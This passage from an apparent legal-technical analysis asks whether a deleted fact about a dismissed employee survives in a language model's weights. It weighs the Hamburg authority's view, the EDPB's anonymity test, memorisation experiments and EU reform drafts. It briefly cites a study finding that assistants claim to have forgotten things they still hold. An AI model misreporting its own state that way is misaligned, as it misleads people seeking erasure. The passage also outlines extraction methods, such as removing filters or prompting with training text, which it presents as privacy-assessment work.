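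The last of these baselines is unusually well controlled, since Anna and the model stay the same. If the assistant mentions a quarrel in 5% of answers after the company has cleared the store, that is roughly how often it makes up a plausible workplace story that happens to be right. But quarrels and dismissals aren't equally easy to guess, so this baseline is more useful for checking the others than for replacing them.

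Running the test also means processing Anna's data again. The company needs to keep her name and the reason for her dismissal until the test ends, and if it rents the model, every question goes to the developer. The questions should therefore ask for the reason without stating it, and the company should delete the transcripts afterwards.

### What the answers can't prove

If none of the 200 answers after deletion gave the reason, the model might still know it. A true disclosure rate of up to about 1.5% would be compatible with that result, because $(1-0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$. In a large company, that rate could mean an occasional disclosure. The calculation assumes the answers are independent and covers only the kinds of question the company asked.

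More seriously, a model can hold a fact and consistently not produce it. In Wang and Song's experiment, Claude and Gemini never filled in a missing occupation. But when asked directly about the names, the two models recognised 92.7% and 98.8% of the public figures, and gave the right occupation for about 92% of those they recognised. The weights were the same in both tests. An employer who tested only the assistant, with its usual instructions, would never have seen it fill in an occupation, and could not have told from this whether the model held the facts.

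Changing the question can have the same effect. In a demonstration in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, the researchers edited GPT-J to give a different surname for the US president. The edited model gave the new name in response to the test prompt but the old one in response to a related question. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe their own results as a lower bound on what the models had memorised.

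A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation either. Staufer and colleagues list four ways a model could arrive at one: it memorised a record, inferred the fact from the context, combined indirect clues in its training data, or relied on what is common in the population. They argue that the output alone can't show which of these happened. The model's confidence doesn't help, because the models they tested often gave confident answers about people who don't exist, such as "+1" for a phone number. In Wang and Song's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14.5% of the invented names and Gemini 19.9%.

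Comparing the model with one that was not trained on the article partly addresses this problem, since answers that come from inference or common guesses should appear in both. The comparison can show that training on the article made a difference, though not where in the weights the difference lies. It is for regulators and courts to decide whether the law requires that much evidence, or whether it is enough that someone can extract the fact with reasonable effort.

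No published study appears to follow a real person's erasure request through a RAG system, from the request to the deletion to the base model's later answers. Mukkuzhi and colleagues have the closest set-up, a hypothetical patient using Article 17, but their records were invented, so the base model could not have learned them, and they leave most of the effect on answers to future work. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether a user can make an assistant forget something by asking in the chat, but its plain RAG system cannot act on such a request and keeps every message. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison, between a system that deleted an exchange and a rerun that never included it, but the exchange came from a conversation, not the training data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* found that assistants may say they have forgotten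 something when they haven't, so an assistant's own report is not good evidence that it has forgotten.

Researchers could build most of the missing experiment from the Hubble models, which are public along with their training data. They would put the biographies inserted in that data into a retrieval store, delete some of them, and ask the same questions of the model trained on the biographies and the matching model that wasn't. The biographies are invented, so the experiment wouldn't involve a real erasure request, but it would measure how often a model can still produce a deleted fact from its weights.

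## Whether model weights hold personal data: the Hamburg paper and the European Board's opinion

If training on the newspaper article left the reason for Anna's dismissal in the base model's weights, she can demand its erasure there only if it counts as personal data in that form. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded that LLMs store no personal data. Five months later the EDPB rejected that general rule and set out a test for whether an individual model is anonymous, which many models would probably fail.

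### Hamburg's technical argument

HmbBfDI makes this argument in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper for companies and public bodies. The argument concerns only the LLM itself. A chatbot also has a user interface, filters and perhaps a retrieval store, and the authority accepts that the GDPR applies when the system as a whole processes personal data.

Before an LLM processes a sentence, software cuts it into tokens and gives each token a number. The authority's example is "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which becomes M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and a full stop. None of these tokens is about Mia Müller. The token "ogen" also occurs in *personenbezogen*, the German for "relating to a person", and "Mü" could also begin *Mühe* ("effort").

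During training, the model learns how tokens relate to one another, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, whereas the embeddings in a retrieval store represent whole chunks of text. In the authority's view, training keeps general patterns and loses the features that referred to particular people. When the model writes a sentence about Mia Müller, it composes it from probabilities instead of looking it up.

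The authority also rejects a comparison with encryption. The right key can restore an encrypted text exactly, but no key restores an LLM's training data.

Most of this description is accurate, but it doesn't establish that the model holds nothing about anyone. No single letter in a text file is about Mia Müller, yet the file can still contain information about her. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), published the same month by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, makes a similar objection. Its author, David Rosenthal, points out that the Hamburg paper covers tokens and their embeddings but leaves out the rest of the network, whose many layers can link a whole name to a fact. When he asked GPT-4o for Donald Trump's date of birth, it reliably gave the right one. He had queried the model directly, without a chatbot or web search, and the date wasn't in his question, so it must have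 come from the model.

The encryption argument is also weaker than it looks. Anna is asking about one fact, so she doesn't need a key that restores trillions of words. A single prompt that elicits that fact is enough to show that the model can output it.

### Hamburg's reading of the case law

The legal argument depends on the word "relating" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. HmbBfDI compares tokens with data that the Court of Justice has treated as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the codes that record a web user's choices about advertising. Each of these either points to a person, as a vehicle identification number does by leading to a car's owner, or records something about one. The authority argues that tokens and the relationships between them do neither. If nothing in the model relates to a person, it doesn't matter what means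 anyone has to identify people.

This compares parts with wholes, since one digit of a vehicle identification number doesn't lead to an owner either. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* adds that the format is irrelevant under the GDPR, since a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data even though nobody can read the numbers in it. An LLM differs from a JPEG because no viewer displays everything it contains and some of its output is made up. These differences make it hard to find out what a model holds, but that is a separate problem from whether it holds any personal data.

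The authority's last argument is about the effort needed to extract personal data from a model. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court held that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The HmbBfDI acknowledges that researchers have made LLMs reproduce training data, but says this usually takes a targeted attack on a fine-tuned model. The attacker needs expertise and must have the training data to tell a real record from an invented one. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but the authority replies that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

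Effort is part of the legal test, so this argument deserves more weight than the one about tokens, but it still doesn't support a rule for all LLMs. As VISCHER notes, anyone can get Trump's date of birth without an attack. Anyone can also check a claim about Anna without the training data, because the article is still on the newspaper's website. The GPT-J and Hubble experiments also extracted personal details from models that had not been fine-tuned, though mostly with prompts taken from the training data. The authority may well be right that extracting data about someone like Anna is usually impractical.

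### What Anna could demand under the Hamburg theses

The authority draws three conclusions:

1. Storing an LLM is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data.
2. The rights of access, rectification and erasure do not apply to the model, but they do apply to the inputs and outputs of an AI system.
3. Developers must comply with the GDPR when they train on personal data, but a violation at that stage doesn't make it unlawful to use the model in an AI system.

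Suppose Anna's employer runs a downloaded model on its own server. On the Hamburg view, the GDPR does not apply to that copy. Anna could demand that the employer delete the article from the retrieval store, along with any saved answer about her dismissal, but she couldn't demand a change to the weights.

It is unclear what erasing an output would achieve, since the model can still give a colleague the same answer later. The HmbBfDI doesn't explain how an operator should comply with an erasure claim in that case. It advises operators to use filters against extraction, though it doubts that the extracted records would be personal data.

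Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in October 2023. According to a footnote in the Hamburg paper, it compared an AI model to a statistical report, which comes from personal data but contains only aggregated conclusions. The comparison fits LLMs poorly because, as *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* points out, nobody can type a name into a statistical report and get an answer about that person.

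Norway may belong on the list too. BVDW's *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission by a German digital industry association, names Hamburg, Denmark and Norway as sharing its view that LLMs capture statistical patterns and do not store retrievable entries about people. But an industry association's summary from August 2025 is weak evidence of what the three regulators think now. The regulators would struggle to defend a blanket rule, because the EDPB has rejected one and told national authorities to take "utmost account" of its considerations.

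### The EDPB's test

The Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. National authorities had no common position on this. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December, concludes that such models do not always fall outside the definition and that authorities must assess each one separately.

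Under paragraph 29, a model designed to supply personal data from its training set cannot be anonymous. The examples are a model that imitates one person's voice and a model meant to reply with personal data from its training when asked about a specific person.

A general-purpose LLM doesn't clearly fall on either side of this line. Developers don't build one as a directory of people, but they want it to answer questions about the world, including the people in it. D64's *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission by a German digital policy group, warns that strict anonymisation could take away an LLM's central function, its ability to represent and connect knowledge about the real world. If knowledge of people is a design goal, paragraph 29 might cover most chatbots. A developer would presumably answer that it wants the model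 to know public facts, such as who runs the country, and has no interest in private ones, such as why Anna lost her job.

For models without that purpose, the EDPB says in paragraph 31 that personal data may still remain "absorbed" in the parameters, represented through mathematical objects. These may look nothing like the original text but still retain its information. If someone can obtain information about an identifiable person in the training data by means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. In paragraph 37, the EDPB adds that encoded information can still relate to a person even if people need software to see the connection, and it considers this particularly true of AI models. It also says that extracted personal data may be inaccurate, so the model's unreliability can't be used as a defence.

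Paragraph 38 explains what an authority should check before it accepts that a model is anonymous, and paragraph 43 turns this into a test with two parts. In notation that is not the EDPB's own, a model is anonymous only if

$$P_{\text{extract}}(i) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{query}}(i) \approx 0 \quad\text{for every person } i \text{ in the training data}$$

The first term is the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about $i$ directly from the model, with little or no use of its ordinary question-and-answer interface. The second is the likelihood of getting such data from queries, "intentionally or not". Both must be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB lists factors that affect these likelihoods, including how unique the training records are, who has access to the model, and how much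 time and money the attempt would take, but it doesn't give a number for "insignificant".

Three further paragraphs concern access:

- **Paragraph 44** tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, even if the developer has taken measures to make personal data harder to obtain.
- **Paragraph 46** says the result may differ between a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, and an internal model that only employees can use.
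- **Paragraph 53** accepts that measures affecting a model's outputs can make queries less likely to reveal personal data, but notes that they may do nothing against someone who extracts the data directly.

The controller has to supply the evidence. A successful test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures work, it may conclude that the controller has breached its duty under Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance.

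### Applying the test to Anna's dismissal

The words "for any data subject" in paragraph 43 set a very high bar, and it is hard to see how a general-purpose LLM could meet it. Taken literally, they mean that a model is not anonymous if it learned even one famous person's date of birth in training and anyone can get that date by asking. In Wang and Song's experiment, two current models recognised more than nine in ten of the public figures they were asked about.

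But that doesn't give Anna a right to have anything erased, because Article 17 covers only personal data concerning the person who makes the request. A model may contain a singer's occupation but nothing about Anna, a former employee of a local company. Such a model would fail the EDPB's test while containing nothing for her to erase. Her request needs a narrower version of the test, in which $i$ is Anna and the fact is the reason for her dismissal.

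Consider queries first. If each answer to a question about her has a probability $p$ of giving the real reason, and the answers are independent, the probability of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

BVDW recommends measures of this kind, which estimate how likely someone is to extract a text within a given number of attempts. If $p$ is 0.5% and ten colleagues each ask once, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them gets the real reason. Someone who asks 1,000 times has a chance of over 99%. The same model can therefore look fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

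A high chance of getting the fact at least once doesn't always mean a high chance of learning it. A thousand attempts would produce about five correct answers, and the person asking wouldn't necessarily know which answers to believe, which is the HmbBfDI's point about verification. Five mentions of a copied customer list might stand out if the wrong answers were scattered over hundreds of different reasons, but probably not if "restructuring" came up 300 times.

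If Anna's employer runs its own copy of the model, it must also consider direct access to the model's files. Anyone with the files can remove the assistant's instructions and filters, or measure the probability the model assigns to a sentence about Anna with and without her name. The table shows how the two parts of the test might combine.

| What the employer finds | Likelihood from queries | Likelihood from direct access | Anonymous as regards Anna? |
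|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant regularly gives the real reason | Not insignificant | Not insignificant | No |
| A filter blocks the reason, but the model gives it when someone removes the filter | Insignificant, if the filter is reliable | Not insignificant | No |
| Extensive tests of the assistant and the model find nothing | Probably insignificant | Probably insignificant | Probably |

The second row matters most for distinguishing erasure from concealment. A filter can satisfy one part of the EDPB's test without changing the other, so it can't make the weights anonymous by itself.

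Limiting the assistant to staff may help the employer less under paragraph 46 than it seems to. Fewer users generally mean fewer attacks, but the people most likely to ask why Anna left are her former colleagues, who know her full name, her job and roughly when she went. For a fact about her, an internal assistant may carry a higher risk than a public chatbot whose users have never heard of her. And if the employer downloaded an openly available model, anyone else can download the same weights, even if the assistant is internal.

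If the employer only rents the model, the developer can inspect the weights but the employer can't, so the answer may differ between them.

### The prompt as a key

Rosenthal of VISCHER takes a position between Hamburg's and the view that every LLM is personal data. He accepts that a model can contain personal data, but only what training has fixed as a strong association, usually because it appeared often. He compares this to pseudonymised data in a locked vault, where the prompt is both the key and the means of identifying the person. If nobody is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that brings out a fact about Anna, then in his view the model doesn't contain her data for legal purposes.

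His procedure has three steps. The first is to establish who writes the prompts and who reads the answers. The second is to ask whether these people are reasonably likely to enter prompts that make the model produce personal data it did not get from the prompt itself, and whether they could identify the person. Their interest in doing so matters as well as their ability. The third is to vary the wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If the answer stays the same in substance, the fact is probably in the model, but if it keeps changing, it is probably made up.

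Rosenthal tried this with the privacy activist Max Schrems. When asked in German for Schrems's birthday, GPT-4o answered 9, 14 or 3 October 1987, depending on the temperature. Rosenthal concluded that the model had learned a month and a year but not a day. When he used the name "Maximilian Schrems", the model answered 11 October fairly consistently, which suggests that it had linked a day to the longer name. The dates didn't have to be right for the test, because incorrect information can be personal data too.

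The example shows that a model can output personal data it doesn't hold, and the Hamburg paper's argument also relies on this distinction. But the third step can miss facts that the model has only weakly memorised. In the invented test results for Anna, 12% of answers after the deletion gave the real reason. Under Rosenthal's procedure, this might count as gap-filling, since most answers didn't give it. It would be significant under the EDPB's test, which is based on how likely someone is to obtain the fact and doesn't require the model to be consistent.

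The second step is particularly relevant to retrieval systems. Rosenthal argues that a company may be able to treat its model as free of personal data if it uses the model only to process language and all facts about people come from the prompt or a retrieval store. That describes Anna's employer well while the article is in the store. The argument is less convincing after the deletion, because a colleague who asks why she left could then draw out facts about her from the model itself. The employer may not intend the model to answer from memory, but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes did so in Wang and Song's experiment even when they told it to use only the supplied text. The EDPB's phrase "intentionally or not" covers that possibility. Rosenthal wrote five months before the opinion and could not take it into account.

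They also differ on who has the burden of proof. VISCHER says the person or the supervisory authority must show that users are likely to enter a suitable prompt and that the model contains the fact. The EDPB expects the controller to demonstrate that its model is anonymous. Article 5(2) supports the EDPB, at least when an authority is investigating. In practice, Anna should still send the controller a prompt that makes the model output her data. Otherwise, a controller who finds nothing under her name can say there is nothing to erase.

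### How much do models retain?

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* goes further than the EDPB in some places. It argues that if someone can extract personal data from a model by reasonable means, the model itself is personal data. On this view, downloading, sharing or hosting the model is processing and needs a legal basis. The paper also reads the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data count as personal data. That may turn out to be true, but the EDPB says only that authorities can't assume such models are anonymous.

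The paper also suggests that GPT has probably learned about anyone whose information was on a website, which doesn't follow from its own evidence. It cites an estimate that LLMs memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, so at least 90% is not memorised that way. A model can learn a fact without memorising any particular sentence, but the Hubble experiments suggest that this is unlikely for a fact that appeared only once or twice.

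VISCHER argues the opposite, based on file sizes. GPT-3 took up about 350 gigabytes and its training data about 45 terabytes, roughly 128 times as much, so the model can't contain everything it was trained on. This rules out complete storage but is weak evidence about any particular fact, because "Anna was dismissed for copying a customer list" takes up less than a hundred bytes. *Machine Learners* compares training to making a ZIP file, but that analogy is no better, since a ZIP file restores every byte. Neither comparison can replace testing the model on the fact in question.

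The paper also relies on its GPT-J editing experiment, arguing that if researchers can edit a fact, the model must store it. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that LLMs hold only general patterns of language. It isn't evidence about obscure people, because the president's name must appear very often in the training data.

### Song lyrics in the weights

In copyright cases, courts have considered the related question of whether weights can contain a copy of a work. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI (42 O 14139/24). It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could output them in response to simple prompts, and that fixing the lyrics in the weights counted as reproducing them under copyright law. The judgment was open to appeal. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability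 AI*, the High Court in London had held that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy" under UK law because they did not store the photographs.

The Munich ruling undermines Hamburg's technical claim, at least for text that appears very often in the training data. The court found song lyrics in the weights even though the model assembles them from tokens and probabilities, so that process alone doesn't rule out storage. But the court was deciding whether the model contained a reproduction of a work, whereas under data protection law the question is whether it contains information relating to a person. A model could hold the reason for Anna's dismissal without being able to reproduce a single sentence of the article about her. Popular lyrics also appear on many websites, so finding them in a model is weak evidence that it would contain a report from one local paper.

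### The industry's case and the German consultation

On 10 July 2025, Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (BfDI) opened a public consultation to find a workable position with input from people who build, use and study LLMs. The BfDI stated at the time that LLMs can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word or in substance (BfDI, 2025), which already differs from the Hamburg view.

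BVDW, which represents more than 600 companies, defended much of that view in its submission. It argues that weights encode statistical patterns and are not personal data unless they allow someone to identify a person in the specific use. It also says that developers cannot delete or correct a person's data inside an LLM, and that operators protect people better by blocking the outputs concerned. It compares this blocking to the approach in the Court of Justice's rulings on search engines.

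The Hamburg paper reasonably says that the documented cases of extraction almost all involve text that appeared very often or information about public figures, which fits most of the experimental results. But it overstates the case in saying that there is no real-world evidence of a relevant risk for private information, since GPT-J completed some email addresses and phone numbers from its training data. It also treats unstructured text as safer because such text lacks systematic identifiers, but a newspaper article that gives Anna's name and employer identifies her without a customer number.

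BVDW's legal position is less absolute than its opening suggests. BVDW concedes that no single method can guarantee that a model memorises nothing, and that data protection law may become relevant when a model has memorised frequently repeated personal information. In those cases, it argues, processing happens when the data is output or deliberately reconstructed, not in the model's calculations. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that storage is itself processing, which would cover weights that hold Anna's data even when nobody asks a question. The comparison with search engines doesn't solve that problem, because a developer, unlike a search engine with a delisted page, has no separate lawful use for the memorised fact.

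In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) presented the BfDI's evaluation of 30 submissions on its behalf in January. One sixth of the submissions said LLMs can never be anonymous, one sixth said they always are, and two thirds wanted a decision based on the risk in each case. Bortnikov and Gosten note that treating LLMs as always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion.

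| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How high is the risk of extracting personal data? | 37% real or high, 27% low, 16% reduced by protective measures, 11% varies by case, 9% the extracted data are not personal |
| How can controllers respect people's rights, including erasure? | 76% through measures on inputs and outputs, 16% cannot tell whether a person is affected, 4% by changing the law, 4% through machine unlearning |

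These figures show what the respondents preferred, which doesn't determine what the law requires. Companies and industry associations sent just over half of the 30 submissions, while private individuals and civil society groups each sent 7%. One sixth of the submissions is only five.

According to Bortnikov and Gosten, supporters of system-level measures considered filters and training a model to withhold personal data the only practical option at present, though the summary also describes this as treating the symptoms. Deleting data effectively would mean removing them from the training set and retraining the model, which other respondents considered too expensive. Respondents thought data could hardly be erased reliably from within the model. One observed that even if a developer removed every official picture of Mickey Mouse, the model would probably still learn the character from references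 and copies. The same difficulty would arise if dozens of websites had rewritten the story about Anna.

So most respondents favoured a remedy that Hamburg's theory would also support, though many didn't accept the theory. Someone can think that weights contain personal data and also that blocking outputs is the best anyone can currently do. Whether blocking outputs counts as erasure under Article 17 is a separate legal question. *Machine Learners* similarly argues that practical difficulties do not make the GDPR inapplicable, but suggests that some providers might be able to filter results instead of removing data from the model.

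The BfDI has not yet issued a rule based on the consultation. In 2025 it also published an AI guide for federal bodies, which lists memorised personal data among the challenges and suggests filters to reduce extraction, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection*. In May 2026, the BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) described the consultation's findings as the basis for its further thinking on memorised data and called on lawmakers to create specific legal grounds for AI. It did not state whether a developer must remove a person's data from the weights. Even if the BfDI takes a position, a private employer in Hamburg would still answer to the HmbBfDI, because the BfDI mainly supervises federal bodies and telecommunications companies.

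## Personal data for whom: the SRB judgment and the proposed new definition

The same model file can be on the developer's servers, on a machine at Anna's former company and on the laptop of a student who has never heard of her. Under the EDPB's two-part test for models, the relevant means are those that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which suggests that the file contains personal data in all three places or in none. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that information can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The EU institutions have spent the past year arguing over how to write that idea into the GDPR, and some of the proposed wordings would change the developer's obligations to Anna.

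### From *Breyer* to *SRB*

Patrick Breyer sued to stop German federal websites from storing visitors' IP addresses. Internet providers often give a customer a different address for each connection, so a website's operator sees only a number, while the provider knows which customer was using it. In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court held that an address can be personal data even if no single organisation has all the information needed to identify the visitor.

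As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016) explains, the Court also asked whether combining the address with the provider's records was a means reasonably likely to be used to identify the visitor. It held that the address was personal data for the website's operator if the operator had legal means of making that identification with the provider's information. German law seemed to offer a route through the authorities after a cyberattack. Information held by someone else therefore counts only if the holder of the data can realistically obtain it.

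The later case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, made a preliminary decision on whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, then invited their comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte, which it had hired to assess how the bank's resolution had affected the shareholders and creditors. The SRB had replaced names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The dispute was over whether this made the comments anonymous, though SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) calls them "anonymised".

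Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025). The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

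The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. So if the company removed Anna's name from the manager's note about the quarrel but kept his, the note would still be personal data about him.

The Court rejected the view that pseudonymised data are personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key to the codes. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. But the Court didn't need to settle that to decide whether the SRB should have told those people about Deloitte. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to inform people depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data.

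The Court has not said whose viewpoint matters for erasure. By analogy, a developer's duty to Anna should depend on the developer's own means of identifying her, not on those of a company that uses its model. The timing must be different, however, because someone may ask for erasure years after the data was collected. The assessment should therefore take into account what the controller can do on the day it receives the request.

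The relative approach also has a limit, which Germany and Sweden restate in a proposal included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments. If a holder passes data to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, those people count as identifiable for the transfer and for whatever the recipient does next, so the GDPR applies to the transfer even if the holder can't identify anyone itself.

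### Three holders of one set of weights

No court appears to have applied *SRB* to a language model, so what follows is inference. The comparison is imperfect because Deloitte had the comments but not the names, whereas anyone who asks a model about Anna supplies the name in the question. Holders differ instead in how easily they can extract the fact and check it.

**The developer** has the strongest means if it has kept the training text. It can find the newspaper article, give the model the first half and see whether it supplies the rest. In the Hubble experiments, prompts like that worked much better than a name alone. The developer is then in roughly the SRB's position, since it has both the data and something that helps to extract them.

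An operator with a downloaded copy of the model doesn't have the training text but can test the model directly, without any filters. Anna's former employer and the student could both run these tests, but the employer has staff who know Anna and might ask why she left, while the student has no reason to ask about her. If the model memorised the reason for her dismissal, the weights could be personal data about Anna for the employer but not for the student.

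An operator that rents access to a model can only send it prompts, so whether the weights are personal data matters less to the operator than whether the answers are. An answer that gives the reason for Anna's dismissal is personal data in her employer's hands under any of the wordings discussed below, because her colleagues know who she is.

The EDPB adopted its opinion on models almost nine months before *SRB*, so a holder could now argue that "anyone else" in that opinion should mean only people it gives the model to or could realistically get help from. That argument would be much more useful to the student than to a developer with thousands of customers.

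### Can the retrieval store identify people in the weights?

An operator's store may contain many names, job titles and dates, which make it easier to ask a model precise questions. While the newspaper article is in the store, the employer can also paste the article's opening into a prompt and compare the answer with the original. This comparison partly answers the Hamburg authority's objection that an attacker can't tell a real record from an invented one.

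Deleting the article removes that convenient check. This probably changes very little for Anna, because her former colleagues remember her name, the article is still on the newspaper's website, and the company knows from her erasure request whom to look for.

It could matter more for someone whose name the model never learned. Suppose a customer, Ben, once wrote about an illness on a public forum under the nickname "bluefinch82". The base model memorised the posts. Nothing in its training connected the nickname with Ben, but a support record in the company's retrieval store connects them.

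This is much closer to *SRB*. The nickname works like one of the SRB's codes, and the support record is the key. While the company has the record, an employee could find the nickname in it and ask the model what bluefinch82 had written. Once the company has deleted the record and every copy of it, it may have no reasonable way to connect the posts with Ben. The posts in the weights might then stop being personal data *for that company*, although the weights haven't changed. The Austrian authority's reasoning in the insurer's case is consistent with this, since it accepted that a controller can erase data by removing the link to the person.

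This argument has several weak points. Ben may have written enough about his job and town for someone to recognise him without the record. An ordinary web search for a nickname he uses on other sites may reveal his name. Under *Breyer*, the company would also have to consider whether it had a legal way to get his name from the forum. The argument would apply only to the company, because the forum's operator could still identify him.

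Deleting a store entry can therefore change the status of the weights only if the entry supplied a link that the holder can't easily replace. Deleting Anna's entry doesn't change their status, because the article connected her dismissal with her name, and the model may have learned them together.

### The Commission's wording

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May from the body that represents the member states' governments, reproduces them. In substance they are:

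- information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone merely because one entity can identify that person;
- it is not personal data for an entity that can't identify the person by means that entity is reasonably likely to use;
- it does not become personal data for that entity merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

A new Article 41a would also let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain entities.

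The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion, which they adopted on 10 February 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). White quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also objects to a test centred on the controller, because people can now identify someone through inference, correlation and links between datasets. An LLM makes some of that easier, so the objection has practical relevance here.

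Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR* (2026) defends the Commission by arguing that the Court has long judged identifiability from the position of the particular holder, so the proposal doesn't just pick one convenient element out of one judgment. This is a good defence of the relative test, but it is harder to extend to the sentence about later recipients. If Germany and Sweden restate the case law correctly, the sender's transfer already counts as processing of personal data when the recipient can identify the person, whereas the recital accompanying the Commission's text would make the information personal only for the recipient.

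That difference could matter a lot for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Suppose the developer convinces an authority that it has no reasonable means of identifying Anna in the weights. Her former employer then downloads the model, asks about her and gets the reason for her dismissal. Under the Commission's wording, the employer would hold personal data about her but the developer would not, so she would have no claim to erasure against the organisation best able to change the model.

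The developer would still have to show that it lacked the means to identify Anna, which would be difficult while it had the article in its training text and could prompt the model at almost no cost. However, the wording would give developers a reason to delete their training text and avoid testing for memorised facts, which is an odd incentive for a privacy law. Anna might also send the developer a prompt that gets the model to identify her. It is unsettled whether a means counts when the person herself has supplied it, but it would be strange for a controller to claim that it couldn't identify someone after she had explained how.

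### What the governments and Parliament want

A leaked Council draft of 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In April Cyprus, which was chairing the talks, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that most governments wanted to keep the existing definition and drop Article 41a. Cyprus instead proposed a new Article 29a, which would move part of the GDPR's recital on identifiability into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. The opinion wouldn't directly bind controllers or national authorities, but it could lead to a binding EDPB decision in a particular case.

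The Council's May draft adds a recital under which the controller or processor should assess identification in light of its own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". (A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud host might.) A developer could cite that phrase to argue that it had no tool for finding Anna in its weights, but prompting its own model is also an actual capability and is often sufficient to identify her.

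Germany and Sweden, with Denmark's support, wanted Article 29a to state the relative test outright. Their version has two exceptions that the Commission's lacks. An entity couldn't rely on its own inability to identify people if it made the data available to someone who could, and processors couldn't rely on it at all. Czechia objected to leaving such an important matter to a non-binding opinion. It also warned that the presidency's later wording on relative anonymity could invite misuse through artificial chains of controllers. Similar chains already exist in the AI industry for ordinary commercial reasons, where one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it.

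The governments' ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October and agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (White and The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data, while *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes "a relative definition of personal data" backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. Both descriptions can be right, because the definition in Article 4(1) can stay the same while another article changes how controllers apply it. Rudl writes that the definition is unchanged only on the surface.

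Parliament had no position when the Council reached its own, and Rudl expected Parliament's in February 2027. Rijo counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the work, said in July that the reform shouldn't amend the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The Council can't start negotiating until Parliament has adopted its position, so the existing definition still applies in December 2026.

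The EDPB was still preparing its guidelines on anonymisation in February 2026 and has since published them as Guidelines 02/2026. They can't override *SRB*. If Article 29a became law, it would require a further EDPB opinion.

The table applies each wording to weights that have memorised the reason for Anna's dismissal. Its entries are inferences from drafts and case law, not rulings.

| Wording | Developer that publishes the weights | Employer that runs a downloaded copy |
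|---|---|---|
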